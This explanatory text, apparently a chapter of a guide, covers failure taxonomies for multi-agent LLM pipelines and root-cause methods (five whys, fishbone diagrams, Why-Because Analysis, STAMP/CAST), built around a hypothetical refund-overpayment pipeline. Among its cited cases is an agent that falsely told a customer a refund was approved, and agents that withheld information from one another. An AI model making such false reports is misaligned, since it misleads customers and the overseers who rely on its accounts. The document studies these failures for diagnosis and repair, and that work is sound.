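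Cemri and colleagues used what they had seen in the traces to modify two systems. In ChatDev, they first rewrote the agents' role descriptions so that only superiors could end a conversation and the testing agent had to look for cases specific to the task. In a separate change, they let the process loop back. It ended only when the "chief technology officer" confirmed that the program satisfied all reviews, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds.

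| ChatDev version | 32 programming tasks | HumanEval, a public coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New role descriptions | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New order of work | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The paper reports gains of 9.4% and 15.6%, meaning percentage points, on the 32 tasks, which ranged from a body-mass calculator to a two-player chess game. The original version solved 8 tasks, the version with new role descriptions solved 11, and the version with the new order of work solved 13. A difference of three or five tasks is encouraging but could be partly luck, and the gains on HumanEval were at most 1.9 points.

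Results for the second system, an AG2 team solving 200 maths problems, were more reliable because the researchers ran each version six times. With GPT-4, a better prompt with a verification section raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but splitting the work among three specialised agents raised it only to 85.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain. With GPT-4o, each change brought accuracy to about 89%.

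These experiments support the claim that design matters, since the underlying model stayed the same. They are weaker evidence about any particular failure mode, because the new role descriptions changed both who could end a discussion and how thoroughly the tester worked, and it is unclear which change helped. The researchers describe the improvements as limited.

### Later taxonomies

Qi and colleagues group failure taxonomies by whether they follow the structure of the system, the stages of a run, or the life of a failure from cause to repair. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the last approach, which suits an investigator who has to fix something. The researchers collected 307 failed runs from ten workflows on Dify and Coze, two platforms where users build pipelines by connecting blocks on a screen.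 Users had shared 14 of the failures publicly, and the rest came from the researchers' own test runs.

Three annotators looked for the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They then named a root cause at one of three levels. Agent-level causes include poor prompts and limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning. Structure-level causes include missing input checks and badly ordered steps, and platform-level causes include network trouble. Each cause comes with a type of repair. In 32% of the failures, the failure became visible in a block other than the faulty one.

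*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline that was itself built to find root causes. One agent directs the investigation of a cloud outage, and a second turns its instructions into code that searches the measurements and logs. The researchers ran this system on 335 recorded incidents with each of five models, for a total of 1,675 runs. The best model fully identified the cause in 12.5% of incidents. To classify the failures, the researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do an open-ended review of the runs, and they merged its findings into 12 "pitfalls". Claude Code then answered a yes-or-no question about each pitfall, and people verified the classifications.

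The director misread the data in 71.2% of the runs and overlooked relevant components or measurements in 63.9%. In 39.9% it mistook a symptom for the cause, as an investigator of the refund run might by blaming the payment. Errors between the agents were less common. The most frequent was code that did not carry out the director's instruction, which occurred in 18.8% of the steps examined.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou et al., October 2026) classifies errors in 3,211 failed debates, in which agents discussed a question over several rounds. Language models largely built the taxonomy from the traces, under six broad headings that the researchers supplied. Three people who had not seen the taxonomy described the errors in 200 of the debates, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of its specific labels. The most common problem, failure to recover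 from a mistake, appeared in 94.9% of the debates. The agents agreed on an answer too early in 59.6%. Many errors arose in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Data | Most frequent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Faulty behaviour in the trace | 1,642 runs, including successes | Step repetition (15.7% of labels) |
| Ma and colleagues | Causes, matched to repairs | 307 failed runs | Limits in knowledge and reasoning, poor prompts |
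| Kim and colleagues | Errors in diagnosing cloud outages | 1,675 runs of one system | Misread data (71.2% of runs) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Errors in debates between agents | 3,211 failed debates | Failure to recover (94.9% of debates) |

The percentages in the last column have different denominators, so they can't be meaningfully ranked. The taxonomies also differ on what counts as a failure type. Repetition is the most common mode in MAST, but Ma and colleagues dismiss it as "merely a surface-level symptom", because a developer who learns that an agent repeated a step still doesn't know what to repair. Kim and colleagues keep it as a type but attribute it to a directing agent that had no record of earlier attempts and could not see that an instruction had already failed.

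Studies also disagree on whether failures come mainly from the system or from individual agents. Cemri and colleagues attribute the largest share to system design, whereas most causes in Ma and colleagues' data are at the agent level. Part of this disagreement is only about classification, since an ambiguous prompt counts as a design issue in MAST but as an agent-level cause in the later taxonomy.

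Kim and colleagues attribute the two most common pitfalls to the shared architecture because all five models showed them often. This inference seems too strong. They tested only one architecture, so weaknesses common to language models or the difficulty of the task could also explain the result. They also describe misreading data as a known tendency of language models, which weakens the case for blaming the architecture.

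MAST's categories reflect the systems they were derived from, so they miss some failures that occur in other systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep their own private context, as agents from different companies might. It finds that step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset have no counterpart among these agents, because those failures require a shared process. It also identifies failures that MAST lacks, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a capability it needs.

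Different papers can also use the same label to mean different things. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that settled near a midpoint when under pressure to agree. It reports that no single MAST mode fits this case and chooses mode 2.4 as the closest, explaining it as agents interpreting the same target differently. In MAST, however, mode 2.4 means withholding information. Label counts from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same definitions.

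### What a label proves

The checker in the refund pipeline never compares the amount with the rule, so the label "incomplete verification" fits every run, including those in which the customer receives the right sum. If the shop handled 1,000 complaints and got 990 right, the label would apply to all 1,000. It describes a real weakness, but it cannot explain what was different about the ten runs that failed.

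*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which an agent diagnosed faults in computer systems. Over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained step repetition. This is unsurprising, since an engineer also checks the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, so it may sometimes have failed because it stopped checking too soon.

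Cemri and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs. In MetaGPT, disobeying the task specification was twice as common in successes (33.3%) as in failures (16.7%). They call not recognising when to stop and withholding information more "fatal" because these appeared only in failed runs. The percentages are consistent with 30 runs for each of two frameworks, with 38 failures in total. That would mean agents didn't recognise when to stop in only four runs and withheld information in only two. If not recognising when to stop were unrelated to success, all four of those runs would still have been failures about 15% of the time.

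Larger samples reduce the role of chance but don't solve other problems. Sebin and colleagues divide the modes into fatal and non-fatal ones by how strongly they are associated with failed runs. They name incorrect verification as the strongest predictor of failure, and later list it among the flaws from which a system can recover. Both statements can be true, since a behaviour can be common in successful runs and even more common in failed ones. But "fatal" suggests that the behaviour caused the failure, which an association cannot show. A hard task may cause both the behaviour and the failure. The behaviour may also result from the failure, for example when a run that has already gone wrong continues longer and gives the agents more time to repeat themselves.

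Knowing that a debate failed can also bias how its errors are labelled. Pitre and colleagues compared their failed debates with 500 successful ones and found at least one error in 91.2% of the successes. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, while premature agreement appeared in 20% of the successes and 71% of the failures. They concluded that recovering from mistakes matters more than avoiding them. However, some of the gap may come from the labelling, because the language model that labelled the failures had a prompt that presupposed failure, whereas the one that labelled the successes did not know the outcome. Failure to recover is also partly defined by the outcome, since a debate that ends with the wrong answer cannot have recovered.

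A smaller comparison in the same paper avoids some of this. It uses 304 debates in pairs, each with one success and one failure on the same question, and the labeller did not know which was which. Premature agreement appeared about equally often in correct and incorrect debates. This suggests that the 71% figure should not be read as the effect of agreeing too early. It does not refute the larger comparison, because the definitions were somewhat different and two runs of the labeller agreed on only 81% of the debates.

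Pitre and colleagues themselves warn against treating labels as "single ground-truth causal explanations". Establishing a cause takes a rerun with the suspected behaviour changed.

### Labels in design and monitoring

A designer may not need to know what caused a particular failure. If the checker ignores the amount in every run, it is worth repairing even if this flaw explains none of the past overpayments, because the repaired checker would catch wrong amounts whatever their cause. Counting labels over many runs is a good way to find such weaknesses. Investigators can also use the MAST categories as headings in a fishbone diagram, a chart of possible causes grouped by kind.

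The best evidence that a diagnosis helps with repair comes from Ma and colleagues, who gave a team of repair agents different amounts of information about each failed workflow. The third column shows how often the repaired workflow failed on tasks it had previously handled correctly.

| Information given | Repaired | New failures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither location nor cause | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Location of the fault | 34.9% | 8.4% |
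| Location and root cause | 66.8% | 2.8% |

Knowing the cause nearly doubled the success rate over knowing only the location. This supports labels that name causes, but it does not show that a purely descriptive label such as "step repetition" would help as much. Giving a language model the list of possible causes raised its accuracy at naming the root cause from 9.6% to 27.4%, and adding the location raised it to 45.6%.

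Knowing the type of a failure isn't enough to fix it. Kim and colleagues warned their directing agent about its common pitfalls, such as accepting the first anomaly as the cause. The agent mentioned the warnings in its reasoning but still misread the data. Changing what the agents sent each other worked better. Communication failures fell by up to 15 percentage points when the second agent returned its code and full output along with its summary, and received the directing agent's complete analysis. For the refund pipeline, this suggests that passing on the original rule with its date is probably more reliable than telling agents to write careful summaries.

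Controlled comparisons can show which design changes reduce failures. Pitre and colleagues compared teams of debating agents that answered the same questions and differed in one respect. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, but increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce it.

Labels may be most useful for monitoring a pipeline that stays the same. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that a fixed system often has only a few kinds of failure, which tend to recur, so past cases can help to recognise new ones. Pitre and colleagues trained a model to warn of an error one round before it began, using only the agents' answers and stated confidence. For premature agreement, it gave a timely warning in 69% of the affected debates, and 60%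 of its warnings were correct. These scores measure how well the model predicted the error, but in the paired debates the error was about as common when the final answer was correct as when it was wrong. A trial would still need to show that answers improve when people or agents act on the warnings.

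## Five whys and fishbone diagrams

A label such as "incomplete verification" describes what the checker did in the refund run, but the shop still has to find out why the pipeline had such a weak check. The *five whys* and the fishbone diagram are two widely taught tools for this, both from postwar Japanese industry. The five whys is a chain of questions that leads from a failure back to one underlying cause. Neither tool requires special software or statistics, so a small team can try both on an agent pipeline in an afternoon.

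### How the five whys work

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind Toyota's production system, wrote that the basis of the company's scientific approach was "to ask why five times whenever we find a problem" (quoted in Card, 2016, *The problem with '5 whys'*). He expected the repeated question to make both the problem and its solution clear, which he summarized as "five whys equal one how". Ohno may not have originated the idea. The TWI Institute, a training provider, reports that a Toyota instructor named Kato claimed to have proposed the five questions in reply to a complaint from Ohno. Toyota Europe still presents the technique as its way to find the root cause of every problem.

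The team first writes down the problem, which helps everyone describe it accurately. It then asks why the problem occurred, asks why that answer is true, and continues until it reaches a cause it can act on. The number five is only a rule of thumb, according to NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022).

### Two chains for one refund

Someone investigating the refund run could start from the payment or from the checker's message. The later answers below are invented because the trace alone would not supply them.

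| | Starting from the payment | Starting from the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The shop paid 100 euros instead of 40 | The checker reported success after a wrong payment |
| Why? | The refund agent applied a rate of 50% | It confirmed that a refund had gone out, but not the amount |
| Why? | The orchestrator's summary gave that rate | Its instructions asked only whether a refund had gone out |
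| Why? | The policy agent had retrieved last year's rule | The developer wrote them to catch payments that got stuck |
| Why? | Last year's rule was still in the document store | Stuck payments were the only refund problem the team had discussed |
| Why? | Nobody had the job of removing old rules | The team never listed the ways a refund could go wrong |
| Repair | Give someone that job | Draw up such a list before launching a pipeline |

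Even if every answer is true, the two chains end at different root causes, one in the upkeep of documents and the other in the design of the pipeline. Fixing one would not fix the other. If the old rule were removed, the checker would still miss a mistyped amount. The list might lead to a better check, but a check that runs after the payment cannot prevent it.

Both chains also omit the date that the orchestrator dropped. The investigator could have found it in the left chain by asking, after the second answer, why the refund agent relied on the summary. She asked where the rate came from instead, which was just as reasonable, and no later question led to the date.

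### A single path, and who chooses it

Card shows the same problem with a hospital error in which a patient received another patient's medicine. One chain leads through a missing wristband and a broken wristband printer to the printer's poor design. A second is almost the same but ends at the hospital's belief that printers are not safety-critical. A third starts from two patients with similar names in one room and passes through a staff shortage and a norovirus outbreak to a culture of "just get the job done". Card's full diagram of the incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. He calculates that even a team that produced two chains would find less than 3% of the possible targets for action. The percentage depends on how finely he divides the causes, and some causes matter much more than others, so it does not measure how much prevention the team would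 miss.

Card also objects to the assumption that the last answer is the best place to intervene. A barcode reader that blocks the medicine until a nurse scans the wristband would probably prevent more errors than a better printer, although it acts close to the event. Holding refunds until someone has checked the amount against the current rule has the same advantage. Card thinks distant causes can still be worth addressing, because a change in workplace culture would affect many other kinds of incident too.

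A chain of whys can lead to a real cause and still produce a repair that fails. A popular teaching example, which is partly wrong, says that harsh cleaning chemicals are damaging the Washington Monument. Staff use them to remove the droppings of pigeons, which come to eat spiders, which come to eat midges, which come because the monument's lights go on first in the evening. Card reports that the building was the Lincoln Memorial and that water caused the damage. Pigeons had little to do with it, but midges did swarm to the lights, and turning the lights on an hour later cut their numbers by about 85%. The lights went back to the old schedule after tourists who had come to take photographs complained every day, a problem that asking more whys about the midges would not have revealed.

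John Allspaw, a software engineer, brought similar criticisms to web operations in Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014). He argues that investigators construct causes rather than find them, because they choose where to start asking and where to stop. According to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whom he quotes, they may stop because they have reached a familiar kind of event, a departure from a standard, or the first thing they feel able to correct. They may also have run out of information, or found a cause that does not embarrass anyone important. In the refund case, the model's provider, the shop's developers and the person who maintains the rules would each have a motive to stop at a different answer.

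Allspaw prefers to ask "how" instead of "why". In his experience, "why" easily turns into "who", and the investigation concludes that an engineer needs more training. He asks people how the situation looked to them at each turning point, what they noticed and what they expected. A policy agent cannot give such an interview, but the investigator can reconstruct its input at step 2, including the order of the search results, and interview the people who wrote its instructions.

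A correct refund needs the right rule, the right order value and a working payment tool, and losing any one of them is enough to spoil it. This weakens one of his arguments, which is that success requires many conditions at once, so nobody could name a single cause for a day without failures, and we shouldn't expect a single cause for a failure either. The better argument is that a well-designed system has safeguards, so one mistake does damage only when the safeguards are missing or also fail.

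Some readers of the post replied that Allspaw had attacked a bad version of the method. Bill Wilson, a root cause investigator, wrote that his field had long ago stopped blaming human error, and that complexity makes causes hard to trace but doesn't eliminate them. Allspaw answered that he was objecting to oversimplified causes, and that the simple version of the method was still normal in web companies. Another reader said that Toyota combines the questions with close observation of the event. Card cites a similar warning from Minoura, one of Ohno's successors, against deducing the answers at a desk.

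Careful observation makes each answer more reliable, but it doesn't add the causal paths that a single chain leaves out. NHS England and NHS Improvement call the five whys a "very superficial review of a simple problem" and consider it unsuitable as a key technique for incidents in complex systems. Card would keep it for teaching but drop it from investigations. Dropping it entirely seems a little strict for a short agent run, where writing one chain for each faulty step takes a few minutes and gives the team something to check. The risk is that the team treats the end of any one chain as the finding.

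### When the chain ends at the model

With a language model, unlike a broken printer, a chain of whys can end at a true cause that nobody can act on. tianpan.co's *The Postmortem With No Root Cause* describes an agent that told a customer the company had approved a refund when it had not. When the engineers replay the trace, the agent gives the right answer nine times out of ten. Their chain goes from the wrong message to the model that generated it, and ends with the explanation that the model happened to generate the wrong words.

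The post's first remedy, borrowed from Allspaw, is to ask how the system got into a state where approval was a plausible output. In the example, the customer's record was ambiguous, the prompt omitted that the agent had no authority to approve refunds, and the eligibility tool returned its result before the authorisation tool. The team can change all three. The second remedy is to treat the failure as one draw from a distribution and ask what changes the failure rate. The team might then report that a new prompt cut false approvals in ambiguous cases from an estimated 4% to 0.3%.

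Suppose the search at step 2 returned both rules and the shop's policy agent picked the old one. The shop can rerun the policy agent's step 100 times with the same search results, then 100 times with the year added to each rule's title. If the agent picks the old rule 20 times in the first set and twice in the second, the missing year contributed to the error, even if chance also played a part in the original run. If it picks the old rule 95 times in the first set, chance had little to do with the error, and the investigator can keep asking what in the prompt or the results favours that rule.

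Confirming a low failure rate takes many runs. After *n* independent runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The shop would need about 1,000 clean runs to support a figure of 0.3%.

If removing one condition prevents nearly all of the failures, it seems reasonable to call that condition the root cause, even though it did not produce a failure every time. The post's claim that incidents like this have no root cause in the sense that a standard report form requires therefore goes a bit far.

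### The fishbone diagram

Kaoru Ishikawa, a Japanese quality expert, devised a diagram that covers many possible causes at once. *The Research of Dr. Ishikawa*, a book chapter from the Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers, reproduces his account of its origin. Around 1950 or 1951, he wanted a way to separate an effect from its causes and draw the relationship between them. He used the diagram only in the classroom until 1952, when he introduced it at the Fukiai plant of Kawasaki Steel and found it useful for standardising work. A year or two later, people at a Nippon Soda plant called it a "fishbone". Ishikawa liked the name, but their drawing had only large bones. He suggested that they draw the skeleton of Godzilla and told them that the diagram needed medium and small bones too.

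In a fishbone diagram, the effect goes at the head. Large bones branch off the spine, one for each category of cause. Medium bones show possible causes within a category, and small bones show possible reasons for those causes. According to SAS, a maker of statistical software, teams usually fill in the bones in a brainstorming session.

In factories, the usual categories include people, machines, materials and methods. They suit an agent pipeline badly because it is unclear whether the policy agent, for example, is a person or a machine, but they are easy to replace. An example from SAS about air travel sorts causes into before, during and after the flight. A shop could similarly sort causes by pipeline step, but a neglected document store would have no obvious place because it belongs to no step. MAST's three categories are another option. The version below uses the parts of a pipeline that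 somebody can change. The statement at its head is "The shop overpaid by 60 euros and did not notice for a month".

| Large bone | Medium bone: possible cause | Small bone: possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nobody told the policy agent to look for the current rule | The author of the prompt assumed that the store held only one rule |
| Context and memory | The policy agent already had last year's rule in its context | The pipeline carries notes over from earlier complaints |
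| Handoffs | The summary left out the rule's date | The summary format has no field for a date |
| Tools | The search returned only last year's rule | The search index did not yet include the current one |
| Model | The policy agent saw both rules and preferred the old one | The model favours whichever result comes first |
| Checking | The checker did not compare the amount with the rule | The developer wrote the check to catch stuck payments |
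| Human oversight | Nobody had to approve the payment | The shop requires approval only above 500 euros |

This covers more ground than the two chains did. It includes the missing date and the approval limit, which neither chain mentioned. The fixed headings help because a team of prompt writers might never have thought about approval limits without an empty bone labelled "human oversight".

But every entry is a guess until someone verifies it against the records, and the diagram has no place for the result. The entries under "tools" and "model" contradict each other, since the policy agent cannot have seen both rules if the search returned only one. The entries under "handoffs" and "human oversight" can both be true, and a change to either might have stopped the payment. The weak check can explain only the second half of the statement at the head. The diagram doesn't show which entries exclude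 each other, which can both be true, or which came too late to explain the whole failure.

The investigator therefore has to test the entries in a separate step, by comparing them with the recorded search result, the prompts, the orchestrator's summary and the shop's approval settings.

Critics of the five whys disagree about whether the fishbone is an improvement. Card recommends it as one of several techniques that focus more on the system. In a reply to a reader, Allspaw lists both the fishbone and the five whys among the models he would like to see replaced, and he prefers methods such as CAST, which covers management and feedback. For the refund run, the fishbone is a good list of things to look up, but someone has to look them up before it can help explain the failure.

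### Branches and the tests of Why-Because Analysis

A simple fix for the five whys is to allow several answers to each question and follow all of them. The chain then becomes a tree, or a graph if branches lead back to the same cause. The two chains for the refund fit into one graph under the fishbone's problem statement. The payment chain explains the loss, and the checker chain explains why it went unreported for a month.

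If an investigator adds every plausible answer to a causal graph, it soon becomes as indiscriminate as a brainstorm. A working group at Bielefeld University describes two tests for what to include, both from Why-Because Analysis, a method its developers have applied to aviation accidents. In the *counterfactual test*, the investigator asks whether the effect could have occurred without the proposed cause. If not, the cause is a "necessary causal factor" and she links it to the effect. In the *causal sufficiency test*, she asks whether the effect must occur when all its listed causes are present. If so, the list is relatively complete, and if not, it lacks at least one cause.

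The counterfactual test gives these results for the refund, on the assumption that an approver or a better checker would have compared the amount with the current rule:

| Effect | Proposed cause | Could the effect have occurred without it? | Link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of 100 euros | The summary gave a rate of 50% | No, the refund agent had no other source for that rate | Yes |
| Payment of 100 euros | Nobody had to approve the payment | No, the approver would have refused it | Yes |
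| Payment of 100 euros | The summary left out the date | Yes, the refund agent might have ignored the date | No |
| Payment of 100 euros | The checker ignored the amount | Yes, the check came afterwards | No |
| A month without notice | The checker ignored the amount | No, a better check would have raised an alarm | Yes |

Applying the sufficiency test to the payment chain reveals a gap. According to the chain, the agent retrieved last year's rule because the rule was still in the store. This cause passes the counterfactual test, since the agent could not have retrieved a document that was not there. But it is not sufficient, because the agent could have retrieved the current rule instead if the store also held it. The list of causes is missing either a search that left out the current rule or an agent that preferred the old one. To find out which, the investigator has to check the search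 result, which the original chain skipped.

Both tests apply to one effect and its direct causes at a time. According to the Bielefeld group, the whole graph passes if every such piece passes both tests, so investigators can check a large analysis in small parts. Individual answers can still be wrong. For example, investigators have to judge whether the approver would have refused the payment, which never happened.

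The tests as worded are also too strict for language models. A refund agent could invent a rate of 50%, or receive a summary with the wrong rate and still question it. If "could" includes every output that the model might produce, almost no cause is necessary and almost no list is sufficient. A workable substitute, as with the bad refund message, is to ask whether the failure becomes much rarer without the proposed cause, and whether the listed causes together produce it in most runs. By this standard, the missing date might belong in the causal chain after all, if the refund agent usually stops to ask when it sees last year's date. Finding out requires repeated runs, which take more work than a discussion.

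### An experiment with an agent that keeps asking why

In *Five Whys as an Epistemic-Honesty Scaffold for Multi-Agent LLM Analysis*, Ochi and Uchiyama (2026), working at Rikkyo University with Toyota, had an AI agent ask why. Their pipeline analysed measurements from a factory, so the experiment tests whether repeated whys improve what agents conclude about factory data, not whether the five whys help investigate failures of the agents themselves.

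The pipeline works in rounds. One agent proposes analyses, others run code and read plots, and another collects the resulting claims in a graph that records which ones support or contradict each other. A final agent writes the report. An added reviewer saw only the main conclusion and the questions and answers so far, never the data. It asked one question per round: by what mechanism does the latest claim hold, and "where in the data is that grounded"? It stopped when the answers reached a cause that the data supported, when it judged that the cause lay outside the data, or after eight rounds.

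For comparison, the researchers ran the same pipeline without the reviewer, from the same random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) and for the same number of analysis steps, so the extra questions did not simply add more analysis. The researchers used three seeds for each setup and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

The main test used power measurements from a factory coating process. The data did not include the real drivers of power use, such as production schedules and operator activity. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the pipeline with the reviewer proposed three explanations for a fall in power use and withdrew each after testing it. Seasonal temperatures did not fit the pattern. A supposed break on a particular date turned out to be an earlier change in how much the power varied, with little change in its average. The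 third explanation, a switch between operating modes, failed because the relevant activity had stayed flat. The final report concluded that the data were insufficient to identify a cause. Without the reviewer, the pipeline recommended changing how the operating modes were scheduled, although it acknowledged that validating this would require further logs.

To measure the effect over more runs, the researchers counted "contested" claims. Each claim *a* has a grounding *g(a)* between 0 and 1, which expresses how well the data support it on its own. Its validity *v(a)* also takes account of the claims *b* that contradict it:

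v(a) = g(a) / (1 + Σ v(b))

A claim is contested if its validity is lower than its grounding. For example, if a claim has a grounding of 1 and is contradicted by one claim with a validity of 1, its validity drops to 0.5. Ochi and Uchiyama expect an honest analysis to leave more claims contested when there isn't enough data to determine the cause.

| Analysts / reviewer | Data | Contested without reviewer: mean (each seed) | Contested with reviewer: mean (each seed) |
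|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku / Opus | Factory | 5.3 (9, 4, 3) | 9.7 (13, 2, 14) |
| Opus / Haiku | Factory | 15.0 (17, 15, 13) | 19.7 (23, 25, 11) |
| Haiku / Haiku | Factory | 10.3 (18, 11, 2) | 13.0 (34, 5, 0) |
| Opus / Opus | Factory | 9.3 (8, 9, 11) | 9.3 (8, 9, 11) |
| Haiku / Opus | Airline passengers | 7.0 (7, 2, 12) | 3.7 (0, 0, 11) |

The means in the first three rows all rise, but the individual runs hardly support a trend. The count rose in five of the nine pairs of runs behind those means and fell in four. In the third row, a single seed produced the whole increase. Ochi and Uchiyama acknowledge the large variance and rely mainly on the dialogue as evidence. They also tried a public series of monthly airline passenger numbers, where growth and the seasons explain most of the pattern. There the count fell for all three seeds, though for one only from 12 to 11. They take this as a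 sign that the reviewer does more than add doubt. But the airline series is also simpler, and it is a textbook case that the models may have known from training.

With Opus in both roles, adding the reviewer did not change the count, and the pipeline had already concluded without it that the causes lay outside the data. So this kind of reviewer may become less useful as models improve.

The dialogue is more persuasive than the counts because the pipeline ran new tests and dropped explanations that failed them, but it is only one chain from one seed. The reviewer's prompt also included the claim that the origin of such a series often lies outside the data, and an instruction to declare this once the alternatives had failed, so the prompt partly determined the verdict. The researchers did not test whether another sceptical prompt would have worked as well. Nobody knows the true cause of the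 fall in power use, so one of the withdrawn explanations may have been right.

The reviewer's rules are still useful to someone writing a why-chain about an agent pipeline. One is to require specific evidence for every answer. Another is to read the chain forwards with "therefore" between the steps. Reading "the old rule was still in the store, *therefore* the policy agent retrieved it" exposes the same gap as the sufficiency test. A third is to accept that the records may not contain the cause. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, for example, the payment chain would lack evidence from its first answer onwards, and the logging would need to be fixed first.

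## Analysing the system of control with STAMP and CAST

A chain of whys starts from something that went wrong and looks for what went wrong before it. In the refund run there may be little to find, because every agent may have followed its instructions. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built a model of accidents for cases like this and published it in 2004 as STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control and can occur even when every component works as designed.

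### An explosion in which the safety equipment worked

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) illustrates the model with a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the path to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves. A reactor exploded even though the automatic system and the valves had both worked as designed.

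Several things help explain why the operators made the apparent error of turning up the heat when it was already too high. Nobody had trained them for a restart, they expected alarms during one, and they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. They and the plant's designers also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests. Like the refund agent, the operators were relying on outdated information.

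Leveson sorts causes into three levels. The "what" is the event, such as an explosion. The "who" and "how" are the conditions that led directly to it, such as a design flaw or an operator who misses a warning. The "why" covers systemic factors such as poor feedback, production pressure and careless handling of change. Systemic factors contribute to many different accidents, so she expects fixing them to prevent the most harm.

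### Control loops and unsafe control actions

An investigator using STAMP draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a *controller* (a person or a program) directs a process and receives feedback on how it responds.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Control action | A command that a controller gives | The refund agent's call to the payment tool |
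| Feedback | Information that comes back from the thing it controls | The message that the payment succeeded |
| Process model | What a controller believes about the thing it controls | The refund rate is 50% |
| Safety constraint | A condition that the system must always meet | Every refund matches the current rule |

A process model can be wrong from the start or become wrong because feedback is missing, late or incorrect. A controller with a wrong process model can follow its instructions perfectly and still do harm. Leveson therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, rather than by how likely components are to fail and how bad the result would be. Nothing in the refund pipeline enforced the constraint in the table, so by her definition the risk was high before the first wrong payment.

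An *unsafe control action* is one that can lead to a hazard, meaning a system state in which a loss can occur. There are four types of unsafe control action.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The refund agent never pays a refund that is due |
| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The refund agent pays 100 euros instead of 40 |
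| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The refund agent pays before anyone has compared the amount with the rule |
| The command stops too soon or continues too long | Managers suspend all refunds after an incident and forget to lift the suspension |

The payment at step 4 fits both the second type and the third. Recording both helps, because the second suggests getting the right rate to the refund agent and the third suggests moving the check ahead of the payment. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which analyses a system of language models that call other software, instead uses a six-item checklist that divides the same problems more finely: absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early.

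### STPA before an accident, CAST after one

Safety engineers apply STAMP through two main methods. In *STPA* (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts work before any accident. They list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure, look for control actions that could become unsafe, and work out scenarios in which they would. In *CAST* (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), investigators start from an accident. They already know which actions were unsafe and try to explain why the controllers took them and why nothing else in the control structure stopped them.

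*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool built around a language model. The tool's controllers include the model, the programs that validate the model's output, the gate that releases reports and an on-call engineer. The analysis found hazards that include a model call that nobody logs and a report that goes out by email while validation errors are still open. In the email hazard, as in the refund failure, an irreversible action comes before the check.

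### The refund run: losses and control structure

Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides an analysis into five steps. To illustrate them with the refund example, suppose that the policy agent's search returned both rules under the same title, with last year's rule first, and that the agent forwarded the first one.

In step one, the investigator assembles the basic information. The loss is 60 euros, which went unnoticed for a month. The hazard is that the pipeline can pay an amount that does not match the current rule. The investigator inverts this hazard to get the first safety constraint, that the pipeline must not pay such an amount. A second constraint is that if a wrong refund does go out, the shop must find it within a day. The investigator also lists the events in order, in neutral words. "The policy agent returned last year's rule" is better than "the policy agent failed to find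 the current rule", because "failed" is already a judgement.

Step two is the control structure, the map of who directs and who monitors whom.

```
Managers
├─ Policy owner ──> document store
└─ Developers
   └─ Orchestrator
      ├─ Policy agent   (reads the document store)
      ├─ Refund agent ──> payment account
      └─ Checker        (reads the payment account)
```

The policy owner is the employee who writes the refund rules. Only the refund agent can change anything outside the pipeline. The policy agent and the checker inform the orchestrator about the rules and the payments, so they are sensors in STAMP's terms.

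The feedback is more limited than the commands. The developers receive error messages, but there were none. The managers receive a weekly count of closed complaints, which includes those that end in an overpayment. The policy owner receives nothing from the pipeline.

### Why each controller's action made sense

In the third step, the investigator examines each controller in turn. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to record: the controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context that explains them, and the flaws in its process model. The investigator assumes each unsafe action looked reasonable at the time and tries to find out why.

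| Controller | Responsibility | Role in the loss | Context | Flaw in its process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy agent | Find the rule for the complaint | Returned last year's rule | Its instructions asked for "the refund rule", and two documents had that title | The first result was the rule in force |
| Orchestrator | Give each agent what it needs | Left out the date | The summary format had no field for a date | The rate was all the refund agent needed |
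| Refund agent | Pay the right amount | Paid 100 euros | It received a rate without the rule or its date | The current rate was 50% |
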